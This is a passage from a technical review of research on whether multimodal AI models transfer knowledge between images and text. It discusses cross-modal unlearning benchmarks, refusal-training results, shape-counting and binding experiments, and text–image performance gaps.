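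They compared this model with a baseline that had the concept in all its training and a control that had it in none. On 100 questions per concept, models that had learned to draw a colour or shape could not name it and scored at the level of the control. Learning to draw spatial relations and sizes did not help models answer questions about them either, and learning to draw counts helped only slightly. Learning to answer questions about relations, sizes and counts did help models draw them, but learning to answer questions about colours and shapes did not.

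The researchers then trained the models for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing colour or shape in every task, testing them every 200 steps. Models that had previously drawn the concept learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control. Their accuracy, averaged over the extra training, was 13.3 to 27.3 percentage points higher. Earlier practice at answering questions about colours did not help models learn to draw them, and for shapes it helped only a little.

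Generation had therefore left something useful in the weights, even though the first test found no sign of it. The other models' head start could come from a link between the word and the colour, or merely from experience with yellow objects, which the control had never processed. A control that had generated yellow objects without the word in its prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

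The questions in this experiment also came with a picture, so they tested reading rather than recall. The result is a reason for caution about any test that a model takes only once, because a model that scores no better than guessing may still have something to build on.

### Facts the model lacks and facts it cannot put into words

A model that fails the flag question may never have learned what the flag looks like, or it may have learned this but be unable to retrieve it in words. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates these two possibilities for facts learned from text. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25–33% of them when asked in other ways. Across the models tested,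 reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had encoded but could not recall directly.

Prompting a model to draw from a training caption is close to that encoding test. BAGEL drew none of the invented flags correctly, so it had probably not learned them, and its failure to describe them is not evidence for or against transfer. By the same test, SenseNova-U1 had learned most of the jersey numbers, but it could not state them. Both models would have scored zero in a study that tested only typed answers.

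The faces seem harder to retrieve than most facts that a model can't recall from text. Calderon and colleagues found that models often failed questions that reversed the direction of the original text, but could still pick the answer from a list about as well as they could for ordinary questions. Janus-Pro and Harmon also chose from a list, but did little better than guessing. Both are much weaker than GPT-5, so the comparison is only suggestive.

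More sensitive tests might still find traces of the faces. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a language model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a model can complete an answer when given only its first token, with false starts as a comparison. Either method could show whether training on Dulmark's jersey makes "31" even slightly more likely in a typed answer.

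The timing of the practice questions also matters. Li and colleagues trained each aligned model from its original checkpoint on pictures and practice questions together. The practice may have helped the model retrieve facts it would have stored anyway, or it may have changed how the model stored them. A test could distinguish these possibilities by adding the practice questions after the picture training had finished. If the practice helps retrieval, a model that had learned to draw Ostrel's flag but could not describe it might learn to do so from questions about other towns' flags.

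## Deleting knowledge in one modality and testing in the other

Removing a fact can also show whether a model uses the same record of it to answer text and picture questions. Suppose a model can say what is on Ostrel's flag whether the question names the town or shows a picture of its town hall. If both answers depend on a single record in the weights, training the model to fail the text question should make it fail the picture question too. Researchers call such training unlearning, and several groups have deleted facts in one modality and tested for them in the other.

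### How researchers delete a fact and score the result

Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as leaving the data out of training. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey of the field, express this goal roughly as

$$U(A(D), D, D_f) \approx A(D \setminus D_f)$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset, $D_f$ the part to forget and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Retraining a large model for every deletion would cost too much, so researchers fine-tune the finished model and check its answers.

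The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the target facts, which makes the correct answers less likely. It tends to damage other knowledge as well, so researchers often combine it with ordinary training on facts the model should keep:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Other methods train the model to give a different answer or to say "I don't know". In each case, accuracy should fall on the target facts but not on other facts. Both scores are necessary because a model that outputs nonsense would appear to have forgotten the target facts completely if only those were tested.

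The test pictures should also differ from those used for deletion, or a model could pass even if it had lost the knowledge only for those photographs. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found that most benchmarks reuse at least some of their deletion or retention examples in the test. In their own experiments, reuse exaggerated forgetting much more for picture questions than for typed ones.

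### Renaming people the model learned from photographs

Wen and colleagues ran a deletion experiment on their models that had learned about 100 invented people from photographs or descriptions. Gradient ascent damaged the models too much, so the researchers gave every person a new name and continued training, using photographs in some runs and descriptions in others. They then measured how far accuracy on the original names had fallen.

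When the renaming used the same kind of data as the original learning, accuracy fell by a similar proportion on photographs and descriptions. When the renaming used the other kind, accuracy fell more on that kind. A model that had learned people's names from photographs and was then taught new names for them through descriptions lost the old names for descriptions but mostly kept them for photographs. Models that had learned from descriptions also kept more of their accuracy on descriptions than on photographs when the renaming used photographs.

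The model that both learned and lost the names through photographs is the most informative case for text-only queries. It was never trained on descriptions, yet it also lost names that it could previously give in response to them. Answering in text apparently depended on the same weights as recognising photographs. If the model stored each name once and accessed it directly from photographs but indirectly from descriptions, that would explain why renaming through photographs affected both abilities, while renaming through descriptions mostly affected text answers.

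These facts were added recently through fine-tuning, and such facts are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones that they had taught through fine-tuning. Accuracy on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the deletion data, but fell much more slowly on the real ones.

Returning to the weights from before fine-tuning removes a fine-tuned fact at no cost to other knowledge. A fact from pretraining offers no such way back. Under simplifying assumptions, Chew and colleagues prove that deleting one lowers the score on other knowledge by at least

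$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how far the score on the target must fall, and $K$ limits how quickly that score can change as the weights move. $\mu$ describes how sharply other knowledge declines away from the original weights, and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for the original weights being slightly suboptimal for that knowledge. Doubling $\gamma$ quadruples the first term but doubles the second, so damage to other knowledge rises quickly as deletion becomes more thorough.

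### Paired questions about real people and places

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested deleting facts that models had learned in pretraining. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 subjects, including people, landmarks and films, that the models could recognise from both a name and a picture. Each question has two versions with the same answer. For example, one asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the other shows her photograph and asks where the person in the picture was born.

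The researchers deleted the facts using either text alone or text with pictures, and tested each resulting model on both. They used gradient ascent, training the model to refuse, and two preference-based methods, DPO and NPO. DPO trains the model to prefer a false statement to the true one, and NPO makes the true statement less likely in a more controlled way than gradient ascent does.

Before deletion, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.1% of typed questions and 82.6% of picture questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell after full fine-tuning. Each cell gives the drop on the target facts, then the drop on facts about related subjects that the model should have kept.

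| Method | Deleted with text, typed question | Deleted with text, picture question | Deleted with pictures, picture question | Deleted with pictures, typed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.0 / 19.1 | 8.4 / 17.0 | 30.2 / 19.3 | 18.3 / 17.3 |
| DPO | 26.2 / 10.7 | 6.8 / 7.9 | 26.6 / 10.0 | 16.7 / 8.5 |
| NPO | 35.3 / 14.9 | 11.6 / 11.9 | 37.4 / 14.7 | 22.2 / 12.5 |
| Training to refuse | 32.2 / 12.2 | 10.0 / 9.1 | 33.8 / 10.9 | 20.8 / 9.9 |

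Liu and colleagues conclude that deletion with pictures carries over to typed questions better than deletion with text carries over to picture questions. After adjustment for different starting scores, picture-based deletion was 58–61% as effective on typed questions as on picture questions, while text-based deletion was only 27–34% as effective on picture questions as on typed ones. Wen and colleagues found similar rates for learning, at about 62% from images to text and 35% from text to images. The close match may be a coincidence, but in both studies more carried over from images to text than from text to images.

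The carry-over between modalities looks weaker when compared with the drop in scores on related facts. After text-based deletion, scores on picture questions fell by the same amount for the targets as for related subjects, to within a point, except with gradient ascent, where they fell less for the targets. This looks like general damage rather than deletion of particular facts. Picture-based deletion did have a targeted effect on typed questions, lowering scores on the targets by about 8 to 11 points beyond the general damage for three of the methods and one point beyond it for gradient ascent.

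The asymmetry may arise because text-based deletion can change how the model responds to the words "Taylor Swift", which never appear in the picture question. Picture-based deletion can't work through those words, so it may act more on the later steps that produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that text and image versions of a task share more components at that stage than at any other.

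Even for typed questions, text-based deletion removed only part of the model's access to the knowledge. With NPO, the most effective method, the model still answered 49.8% of the original typed questions and 55.6% of reworded ones. In one example, the model replied "I don't know the exact location" to a typed question about Taylor Swift's birthplace, but correctly answered West Reading when shown her picture.

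A more basic limitation of the benchmark for the flag question is that the models probably learned most of these facts from text, and the pictures only identify the subject. Deleting a fact using pictures therefore shows whether the deletion affects typed answers, but not whether the model can state a fact it learned only from pictures.

### Deleting behaviour instead of facts

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the opposite asymmetry. They trained LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS to stop complying with harmful requests, using examples in either text or images. After text-based training, a safety classifier judged fewer than 0.5% of each model's responses to image-based requests unsafe. After image-based training, the results for typed requests varied.

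| Model | Typed requests not refused, before and after | Responses judged unsafe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74% → 40% | 36% → 14% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% → 3% | 15% → 3% |
| IDEFICS | 100% → 32% | 32% → 10% |

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how images reach the language model. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, which they think ties images and text closely together. LLaVA-1.5 places a longer sequence of image vectors beside the words, and IDEFICS reads images through extra layers spread across the language model. But the typed test had only 72 requests, and the models gave 10, 2 and 7 unsafe responses after training. The models also differ in their encoders and training data, so it is hard to attribute the differences to the image connection alone.

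Training only the vision encoder or only the connecting parts did not change how any of the models responded to typed requests, which fits the earlier point that typed questions do not use those parts. Affecting those responses required changes to the language model itself.

This study's results probably differ from UNLINK-VL's because the two measure different things. Balaji and colleagues rewarded refusals as well as penalising harmful answers, so a model could learn a general rule to refuse such requests, and apply it to similar requests in images, without losing any knowledge. The low rates may also be too low, since human reviewers found that the classifier missed about half of the unsafe responses overall and 74% of those produced after unlearning. The researchers could still recover much of the suppressed behaviour after training, and concluded that the training had changed the models'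 outputs more than their underlying knowledge.

The format of the training data also affects deletion. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made text-only examples by replacing the pictures in image-and-text examples with captions. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused or gave irrelevant answers to 29% of unsafe requests. This rose to 35% after training on 1,000 image-and-text examples, 59% after 1,000 text-only examples, and 98% after 500 image-and-text and 1,000 text-only examples.

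The mixture succeeded partly because it contained more examples. A mixture of 500 paired and 500 text-only examples reached 47%, midway between the results for paired-only and text-only sets of the same size. Mixing helped more clearly in a separate task, classifying how harmful memes about COVID-19 are. Training on 200 mixed examples cut accuracy on the target memes to 23%, while training on 250 examples of any single kind left it above 70%. Both tasks test behaviour or judgement, so neither shows that a model has lost a particular fact.

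### Removing access through pictures while keeping the text

Some researchers try to remove a model's access to knowledge through only one modality, such as its ability to identify a private person from a photograph. Chew and colleagues tested RMU, a method that disrupts the internal vectors produced by target inputs, on Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on a classification test of real-world subjects fell from 88.8% to 2.5% with pictures, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% with typed questions. Accuracy on other subjects barely changed with either pictures or typed questions, so general damage to the model does not explain the gap.

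Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, separated the two kinds of access by choosing which weights to change. For each weight $\theta_i$, their method compares the squared gradient on pictures of the target people with the squared gradient on material the model should keep, including typed questions about the same people. The forgetting step changes the weight only if

$$\frac{(\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}/\partial \theta_i)^2}{(\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}/\partial \theta_i)^2} \geq 1$$

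On Qwen2-VL, this lowered accuracy on picture questions about fictional people from 55.2% to 44.0%, but accuracy on typed questions only from 55.0% to 54.4%. Ordinary gradient ascent on the same picture questions lowered picture accuracy to 50.4% and typed accuracy to 46.7%. Typed accuracy fell more even though the deletion data contained no typed questions. It fell by only one point for other fictional people, which suggests that the larger drop was specific to the people targeted for deletion.

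Huo and colleagues allowed both the vision encoder and the language model to change, so their selective method could have made the faces harder to recognise without altering the biographical facts.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, also checked the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The rate at which this reasoning revealed the protected information fell from 50.3% to 7.4% with a target person's picture attached, but only from 22.5% to 19.0% with another picture and from 15.5% to 13.2% with a blank image. The models could also still give the information when asked typed questions. Li, Tan and colleagues describe this as a change in behaviour and do not claim to have found or erased a separate internal pathway.

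Other benchmarks give conflicting results on whether knowledge remains accessible through text or through images after ordinary deletion. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-1.5-13B facts about 100 fictional people, then used gradient ascent to make it forget 50 of them, with both typed and picture questions in the deletion data. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 9.6% on picture questions and from 76.8% to 35.2% on typed ones. They suggest that the deletion training may have broken only the link between image and knowledge. But typed accuracy on the other 50 people, whom the model should have remembered, fell even further, from 76.8% to 29.2%, so most of the loss in text was probably general damage to the model.

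By contrast, *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026), a benchmark of copyrighted characters and logos, reports that gradient ascent and a related method appeared effective at deleting knowledge when tested with typed questions, but much less so when the questions included images.

### One record with several routes, or separate copies

Incomplete deletion doesn't show that a model keeps separate copies of a fact for text and images, because a single copy could produce the same result. Suppose the model stores a fact once, with strength $s$, and the route to it has strength $a$ from a typed name and $b$ from a picture. The model's support for the correct answer is then $as$ for the typed question and $bs$ for the picture question.

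A small step of gradient ascent on the typed question weakens both the route and the record, lowering $a$ by $\eta s$ and $s$ by $\eta a$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, support falls by

$$\eta(a^2 + s^2) \quad \text{for the typed question and} \quad \eta ab \quad \text{for the picture question.}$$

If all three strengths equal 1, the typed question loses twice as much support as the picture question. This happens even though there is only one copy of the fact, because part of the change affects only the typed route. The same explanation could also account for why Fu and colleagues' edits often changed answers to picture questions more reliably than answers to typed ones.

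Complete carry-over from one modality to the other would also be ambiguous, because a broad enough change can destroy two separate copies of a fact at once. In Chew and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, carry-over depended heavily on the deletion method. RMU cut accuracy on picture questions from 74.9% to 4.5%, but accuracy on typed questions fell only from 79.9% to 74.1%. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained facts cut picture accuracy to 4.3% and typed accuracy to zero, though it also damaged other knowledge. Both methods started from the same model, so the difference can't be due to how it had stored the facts.

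Training may also stop the model from stating the fact without removing it from the weights. In Balaji and colleagues' experiment, text-based training cut LLaVA's compliance with image-based requests from 86% to 1%. Yet its internal vectors for harmful images hardly changed, scoring 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. Yao and colleagues report another possible sign of suppression. Their largest mixture for the meme task reduced accuracy on the target memes to 0.7%. A model that had lost the information and guessed evenly among the three possible labels would be right about a third of the time. The model may have learned to avoid the correct labels, or to favour a label that was rare among those memes.

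Deletion through photographs lowered the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' photograph-trained model on descriptions by a similar proportion, which is still some evidence for shared storage. Picture-based deletion in UNLINK-VL provides weaker evidence for shared storage. Selective deletion through pictures is poor evidence for separate copies, because blocking recognition of the subject would have the same effect.

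### Deletion after training and omission from the start

A model that has unlearned a fact was once trained on text containing it, unlike a model that never saw that text. If it still answers a typed question after text-based deletion, the answer may come from remaining text knowledge rather than from images. If it refuses, the deletion training may have taught it to refuse. Filtering the text before pretraining rules out both explanations, provided the filter catches every relevant passage.

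Omitting text from training also changes how much the model can gain from pictures. If the text states that Ostrel's flag has a heron on it, a photograph adds little that helps the model predict the word "heron". Without that text, photographs may be the only source of information that can reduce the loss on examples involving the flag, so the model could learn more from them. Deleting the textual knowledge after training can't reproduce this effect, and may therefore underestimate what a model trained without the text would learn from images.

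A direct test would train two models from scratch on the same text, with every description of the flag removed, and give only one of them photographs of it. If that model answered the typed question correctly more often, the difference would have to come from the photographs. The colour experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* was similar, but its test questions included a picture.

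## Text-only ability before and after visual training

Training two large models from scratch to compare them is expensive, so most researchers use existing models. For example, Qwen2.5-VL is an adapter-based model built from the language model Qwen2.5, and both are public. Researchers can give such a pair the same text-only questions to see what visual training changed.

### What changes besides the pictures

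A difference between the two scores may come from text as well as images, because the captions, questions and answers used in visual training give the vision-language model more text than the text-only model it is compared with. It can learn facts from the captions, and practice at answering questions can raise its scores, even if the images contribute nothing. But captions are short and formulaic, so a model that trains mostly on them may get worse at handling longer prose.

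Amariucai and Warstadt (2024), in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, suspected that captions were the reason earlier multimodal models had often done worse than their language models on text tests. They trained FLAVA, an older design with separate encoders for text and images, from scratch on Wikipedia text and images, using either 10 million or 100 million words and between zero and 4 million images. Images neither helped nor hurt consistently. With 100 million words, the language understanding score was 70.4 without images and 68.9–69.2 with them, and the grammar score was 71.3 without images and 70.5–71.9 with them. They trained only one model for each combination, so differences this small may be due to chance.

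Visual training hurt LLaVA's text-only ability. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA did worse than Vicuna, the language model it started from, on typed questions from MMLU and ARC, which test general knowledge and science. LLaVA's second training stage changed the language model's weights, so LLaVA differs from Vicuna even when there is no image.

### Counting shapes from coordinates

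*A failure of Imagination* distinguishes weak from strong multimodality. A weakly multimodal model can answer questions about an image, but it handles plain text just as a language-only model would. In a strongly multimodal model, visual training has also changed how the model represents text, so it does better on text-only problems that are easier to solve with a picture.

To test for strong multimodality, the researchers wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums. Each instruction gives the coordinates of one line. The model had to say how many of each shape a program would draw, and both numbers had to be right. Counting the shapes is easy in the finished picture, but from the program alone the model has to work out which lines join up and whether the corners are right angles. The researchers also shuffled the instructions, so the four sides of a rectangle could be far apart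 in the text.

On the typed version, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did no better than their text-only counterparts, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, and all four scored far below what the vision-language models scored with the picture. Worked examples and written reasoning didn't change this, although reasoning helped models count the total number of shapes, which requires finding closed loops but not judging angles. LLaVA wasn't useful for the comparison because it got only 6% right even with the picture.

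The researchers then looked for visual structure in the models' internal vectors. They trained simple classifiers to predict the number of each shape from a program's vectors, and separately fitted linear maps that matched each program to its picture, as represented by the vision model DINOv2. Both methods did better than chance and better than the same procedure on a network with random weights, so the vectors contained some visual information. But the vision-language models' vectors usually contained no more of it than their partners' did. The result was the same for ordinary photographs with captions.

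One possible objection is that text training had already given these models all the visual structure they could use. To answer it, the researchers made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The "teacher" received the picture, and the "student" received only the program. Training adjusted the student's weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{Ld} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{h}_S^{(\ell)} - \hat{h}_T^{(\ell)} \right\|^2$$

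where $\hat{h}_T^{(\ell)}$ is the teacher's vector at layer $\ell$, at the point where its answer would begin, and $\hat{h}_S^{(\ell)}$ is the student's. Both are scaled to length 1. There are $L$ layers, and each vector has $d$ numbers. The student thus learned to reach, from the program, the internal state that the picture would have produced.

This training never mentioned counting and used at most four shapes at a time. Afterwards, the student usually beat both Qwen2.5 and the original Qwen2.5-VL on the typed problems, even those with up to eight shapes. The improvement was modest when the prompt included worked examples. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of program, a possibility the researchers raise about their classifier results. The student's MMLU score also fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the models had room to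 improve. Their ordinary visual training apparently didn't lead them to use visual representations when processing text.

This failure is weak evidence about whether a model knows what is on Ostrel's flag. Each program contains everything the model needs to count the shapes, so the test measures a skill rather than knowledge learned from images. A model might be unable to visualise a list of coordinates and still have learned from photographs that the flag has a heron on it.

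### Using knowledge about categories

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* that visual training did help with some typed questions. They turned photo annotations into written descriptions, such as a scene with a dog on a surfboard, and asked questions such as whether the scene contained any mammals. Each question came with four variants about categories that didn't fit, such as fruit. A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by random guessing.

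The vision-language model did better in six of seven matched pairs, the exception being LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna. To explain the improvement, Qin and colleagues considered whether visual training had changed what the models knew about categories or had made them better at using what they already knew.

The evidence suggests that visual training helps models use their knowledge of categories better, rather than changing that knowledge. When asked directly about 276 category relationships, such as whether a cat is an animal, most vision-language models did about as well as their text-only counterparts. The two models in each pair also arranged the categories almost identically in their output vectors, with correlations of at least 0.95, and matched WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings, about equally well.

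Differences appeared only when a model had to apply this knowledge to a scene. In the Qwen2.5 pair, Qin and colleagues compared how close the vector for "dog" was to the vector for "mammal" and to the vectors for the wrong categories. In many layers, this comparison predicted correct answers better for the vision-language model than for its partner. The vision-language model's vectors for whole questions also separated true category relationships from false ones more cleanly. As the researchers acknowledge, these are correlations, so they don't show that the internal differences caused the better answers.

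Qin and colleagues suggest that pictures could help because members of some categories look alike. Horses resemble other equines, whereas fish and mammals share few visible features that mark them as vertebrates. Qin and colleagues measured this similarity on a separate set of photographs and tested whether it predicted accuracy. The estimated effect was 0.52 for Qwen2.5-VL (standard error 0.19) and 0.23 for Qwen2.5 (standard error 0.17). Only the effect for Qwen2.5-VL is statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects is too uncertain to show that visual similarity matters more after visual training. The difference is 0.29, with a standard error of roughly 0.25 if the estimates are independent.

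The extra text in visual training remains a possible cause of the improvements. Some of the models had trained on the original questions about these photographs. To check whether they had memorised the answers, Qin and colleagues removed the scene descriptions, and accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Memorisation is therefore unlikely, but practice at answering questions about scenes could still have helped. Molmo, which showed one of the two clearest improvements, had also been instruction-tuned (trained on requests and good responses), while the base version of Qwen2 it was compared with had not. Both models in the Qwen2.5 pair were instruction-tuned, so their comparison doesn't have this problem.

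### Finding an entry in a long list

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) also uses prompts that contain all the necessary facts. A prompt might state that Mary likes bananas and, elsewhere among many similar statements, that Mary lives in Paris, then ask where the person who likes bananas lives. Qwen3-VL-8B got 76.0% of these questions right, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. Vision-language versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 also did better than their text-only counterparts, especially with long lists. But *A failure of Imagination* describes a stage of Qwen2.5-VL's training that adapts it to long videos, and practice with long inputs could have helped even if the pictures themselves did not.

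To study the effect in a more controlled setting, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small transformer on a similar puzzle. The prompt pairs colours with shapes, then shapes with items, and asks which item goes with a colour. The model trained on lists of up to eight shapes and solved these perfectly, but its accuracy on longer lists was 37.2%. The researchers then trained it further with pictures in place of the list of coloured shapes, before returning to text. After this, its accuracy on longer typed lists was 69.5%.

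Buzeta and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the model links pieces of information. With positional binding, the model can find the green shape by locating "green" in, say, the third pair and then retrieving the third shape. This tends to fail when a list has more pairs than any the model trained on. With symbolic binding, the model carries over the content itself, such as "green" or "triangle", so the length of the list matters less. Training on pictures should favour symbolic binding because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, which makes position a poor guide. The model then apparently keeps using symbolic binding when it returns to text.

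Researchers copied internal vectors from one puzzle into the model's processing of another. They designed the puzzles so that the model's answer would depend on whether the vectors held a position or content. In the last layer, the text-trained model relied almost entirely on position, while the picture-trained model relied mainly on content. The released Qwen models shifted in the same direction. The ratio of symbolic (content-based) to positional binding was 1.82 in Qwen3 and 2.46 in Qwen3-VL, though it rose only from 1.22 to 1.28 in the Qwen2.5 pair.

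The pictures contributed less than the full rise from 37.2% to 69.5%. An image takes up many more positions than a short list, so Buzeta and colleagues trained a comparison model with meaningless filler between the pairs. Their appendix shows that the picture-trained model also went through this filler training and that, unlike the comparison model, it received extra training on text.

| Training after the original text puzzles | Accuracy on longer lists | Standard error |
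|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Filler | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Filler, extra text, pictures, more text | 69.5% | 3.3 |

The fairer comparison is therefore between 57.5% and 69.5%. The 12-point difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The extra text also included practice at naming the shape paired with a colour, which is the first step of the puzzle. The change in binding is better supported, because the model trained with filler still relied mostly on position. But separating the effect of the pictures from that of the extra text would require a control model trained on every text stage but no pictures.

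### Changing the mixture of training data

Researchers can also vary the training data instead of comparing finished models. In one set of runs, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept the amount of ordinary text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data, which trains the model to write captions. As the share of this data grew, scores on 11 language benchmarks fell slightly and perplexity got marginally worse. Adding the same amounts of image-generation data caused only small fluctuations, whether or not the model was given captions to generate the images from.

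The researchers attribute most of the decline to how much captions differ from ordinary text. *Beyond Language Modeling* supports this view with a comparison of several mixtures, each combining 520 billion text tokens with a similar amount of visual data. Text with video gave the best perplexity of these mixtures and beat text alone on one of two test sets, while text with captioned images from the MetaCLIP dataset gave the worst.

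Captions can't be the whole explanation, though. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* finds that training on ordinary photographs also made perplexity slightly worse, even though most had no captions, and attributes this to competition for capacity. Video raised perplexity by 0.052, which conflicts with the favourable result for video in *Beyond Language Modeling*.

The amount of text in training affects a model's text ability far more than the kind of visual training does. In runs of a trillion tokens, raising the share of text from 10% to 90% cut perplexity from 19.27 to 15.48. With text fixed at half, perplexity stayed between 15.98 and 16.06 as the share of image understanding rose from 5% to 45% and image generation made up the rest.

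Experiments that replace text with images are also hard to interpret. In *Should VLMs Be Pre-Trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) took a language model that was 80% of the way through its text training and trained it on another 28 billion tokens. A small share of captioned images slightly improved its text scores. Larger shares lowered them, and training on images and captions alone caused a sharp drop. Every added image token meant one fewer token of ordinary text, so the decline doesn't show that images themselves harm language ability.

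### Keeping the captions and removing the pictures

The cleanest evidence comes from two studies by the same group, which used the same amounts of data. Wu, Wu and colleagues (*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, 2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text plus up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated web documents. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, but the models got better at answering typed questions about spatial reasoning. With the full amount of image data, models also needed about 10% less computing on ordinary text to predict it equally well. Either the pictures or the accompanying text could have produced these benefits.

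*More Than Seeing*, the group's later study, separates the effect of the images from that of their accompanying text by replacing the images with blank padding and keeping all the text. Wu and colleagues found that loss on ordinary text differed by between −0.095% and +0.128%, with an average of almost exactly zero, so the 10% saving probably came from the accompanying text. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also nearly the same with and without images.

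Some of the spatial improvement did depend on the images. At the largest model size, the version trained with images kept a fairly steady lead on text-only problems about locating objects, navigating and planning a sequence of moves. Its lead in geometry, spatial relations and physical common sense was less consistent. Captions can't explain the lead because both versions had the same text. However, Wu and colleagues do not show that the lead would recur if they retrained the models from different random starting weights.

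This is a small but real sign of strong multimodality, which *A failure of Imagination* did not find. The difference in results could come from the tasks or from the training. Wu and colleagues' models processed images from the start, while Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral began as already trained language models.

### Better use, new skills and new facts

Visual training could improve a model's answers to text questions by helping it use knowledge it already has, teaching it a general skill or giving it new facts. Qin and colleagues tested the use of existing knowledge and found an improvement, though its cause is uncertain. The shape-counting, retrieval and spatial studies tested general skills and had mixed results. None of these studies tested whether a model had learned a new fact from a picture.

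The general benchmarks don't fill this gap. Only two of the 11 in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, require the model to supply facts in its own words, and many of those facts probably appear in its training text. If a model learned the answer to one extra question in every thousand from images, its score would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. In the runs where half the training data was text, average language accuracy varied by more than one percentage point between mixtures. A model could therefore learn thousands of facts from images without visibly changing its benchmark scores.

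The model pairs in *More Than Seeing* come close to the direct test described earlier, in which two models are trained on the same text and only one is also trained on the photographs. However, *More Than Seeing* does not include text questions about details that appear only in the photographs.

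## The same problem given as text and as an image

Some researchers give a model each question twice, once as typed text and once as a picture of the same words. The model stays the same, whereas before-and-after studies change its training and repeat the same questions. The difference between the text and image scores is the text–image performance gap. Many papers call it the "modality gap", a term that can also mean the distance between a model's vectors for images and for text.

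### Separating misreading from wrong answers

In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave models each question in three forms: typed, as a picture, and partly typed and partly in a picture. A model might fail the picture version only because it misread it, so in a separate test the model just had to transcribe the picture. The researchers could then compare answers on only the questions the model had transcribed perfectly. They also used large black print on white and left out long questions and mathematical typesetting.

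Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, went a step further and gave the model's own transcription back to it as a typed question. This divides the gap into two parts:

$$A_{\text{typed}} - A_{\text{picture}} = (A_{\text{typed}} - A_{\text{transcript}}) + (A_{\text{transcript}} - A_{\text{picture}})$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy with that kind of input. The first bracket is the cost of errors in the transcription, and the second is the further cost of working from the picture. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.53% with typed text, 76.40% with its own transcriptions and 70.87% with pictures. The two parts are −0.87 and 5.53 points, which add up to a gap of 4.66.

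Lau and colleagues also sorted the model's answers to the pictures by whether it had transcribed the problem correctly.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcription | 351 | 133 |
| Incorrect transcription | 5 | 11 |

The model transcribed the problem correctly in 133 (92%) of its 144 wrong answers to the image problems, which the researchers take as evidence that misreading is not the main problem. But the model also got about 122 of the typed problems wrong, only about 22 fewer than with images, so most of the 133 errors would probably have happened without the picture.

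If the typed error rate, 24.5%, applied equally to both rows of the table, the model would have made about 118 errors on the 484 problems it read correctly and 4 on the 16 it misread. It actually made 133 and 11, so about 15 of those 22 extra errors were on problems it read correctly and about 7 were on problems it misread. Problems that are hard to read may also be hard to solve, so misreading probably caused fewer than 7.

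### Different answers after correct reading

Van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models and measured how often each gave the same answer to all three forms of a question. On perfectly transcribed questions, the rate ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. No model's rate fell by more than 1.6 percentage points when misread questions were included. Of the questions it could solve in at least one form, even GPT-5-mini failed 8.7% in another.

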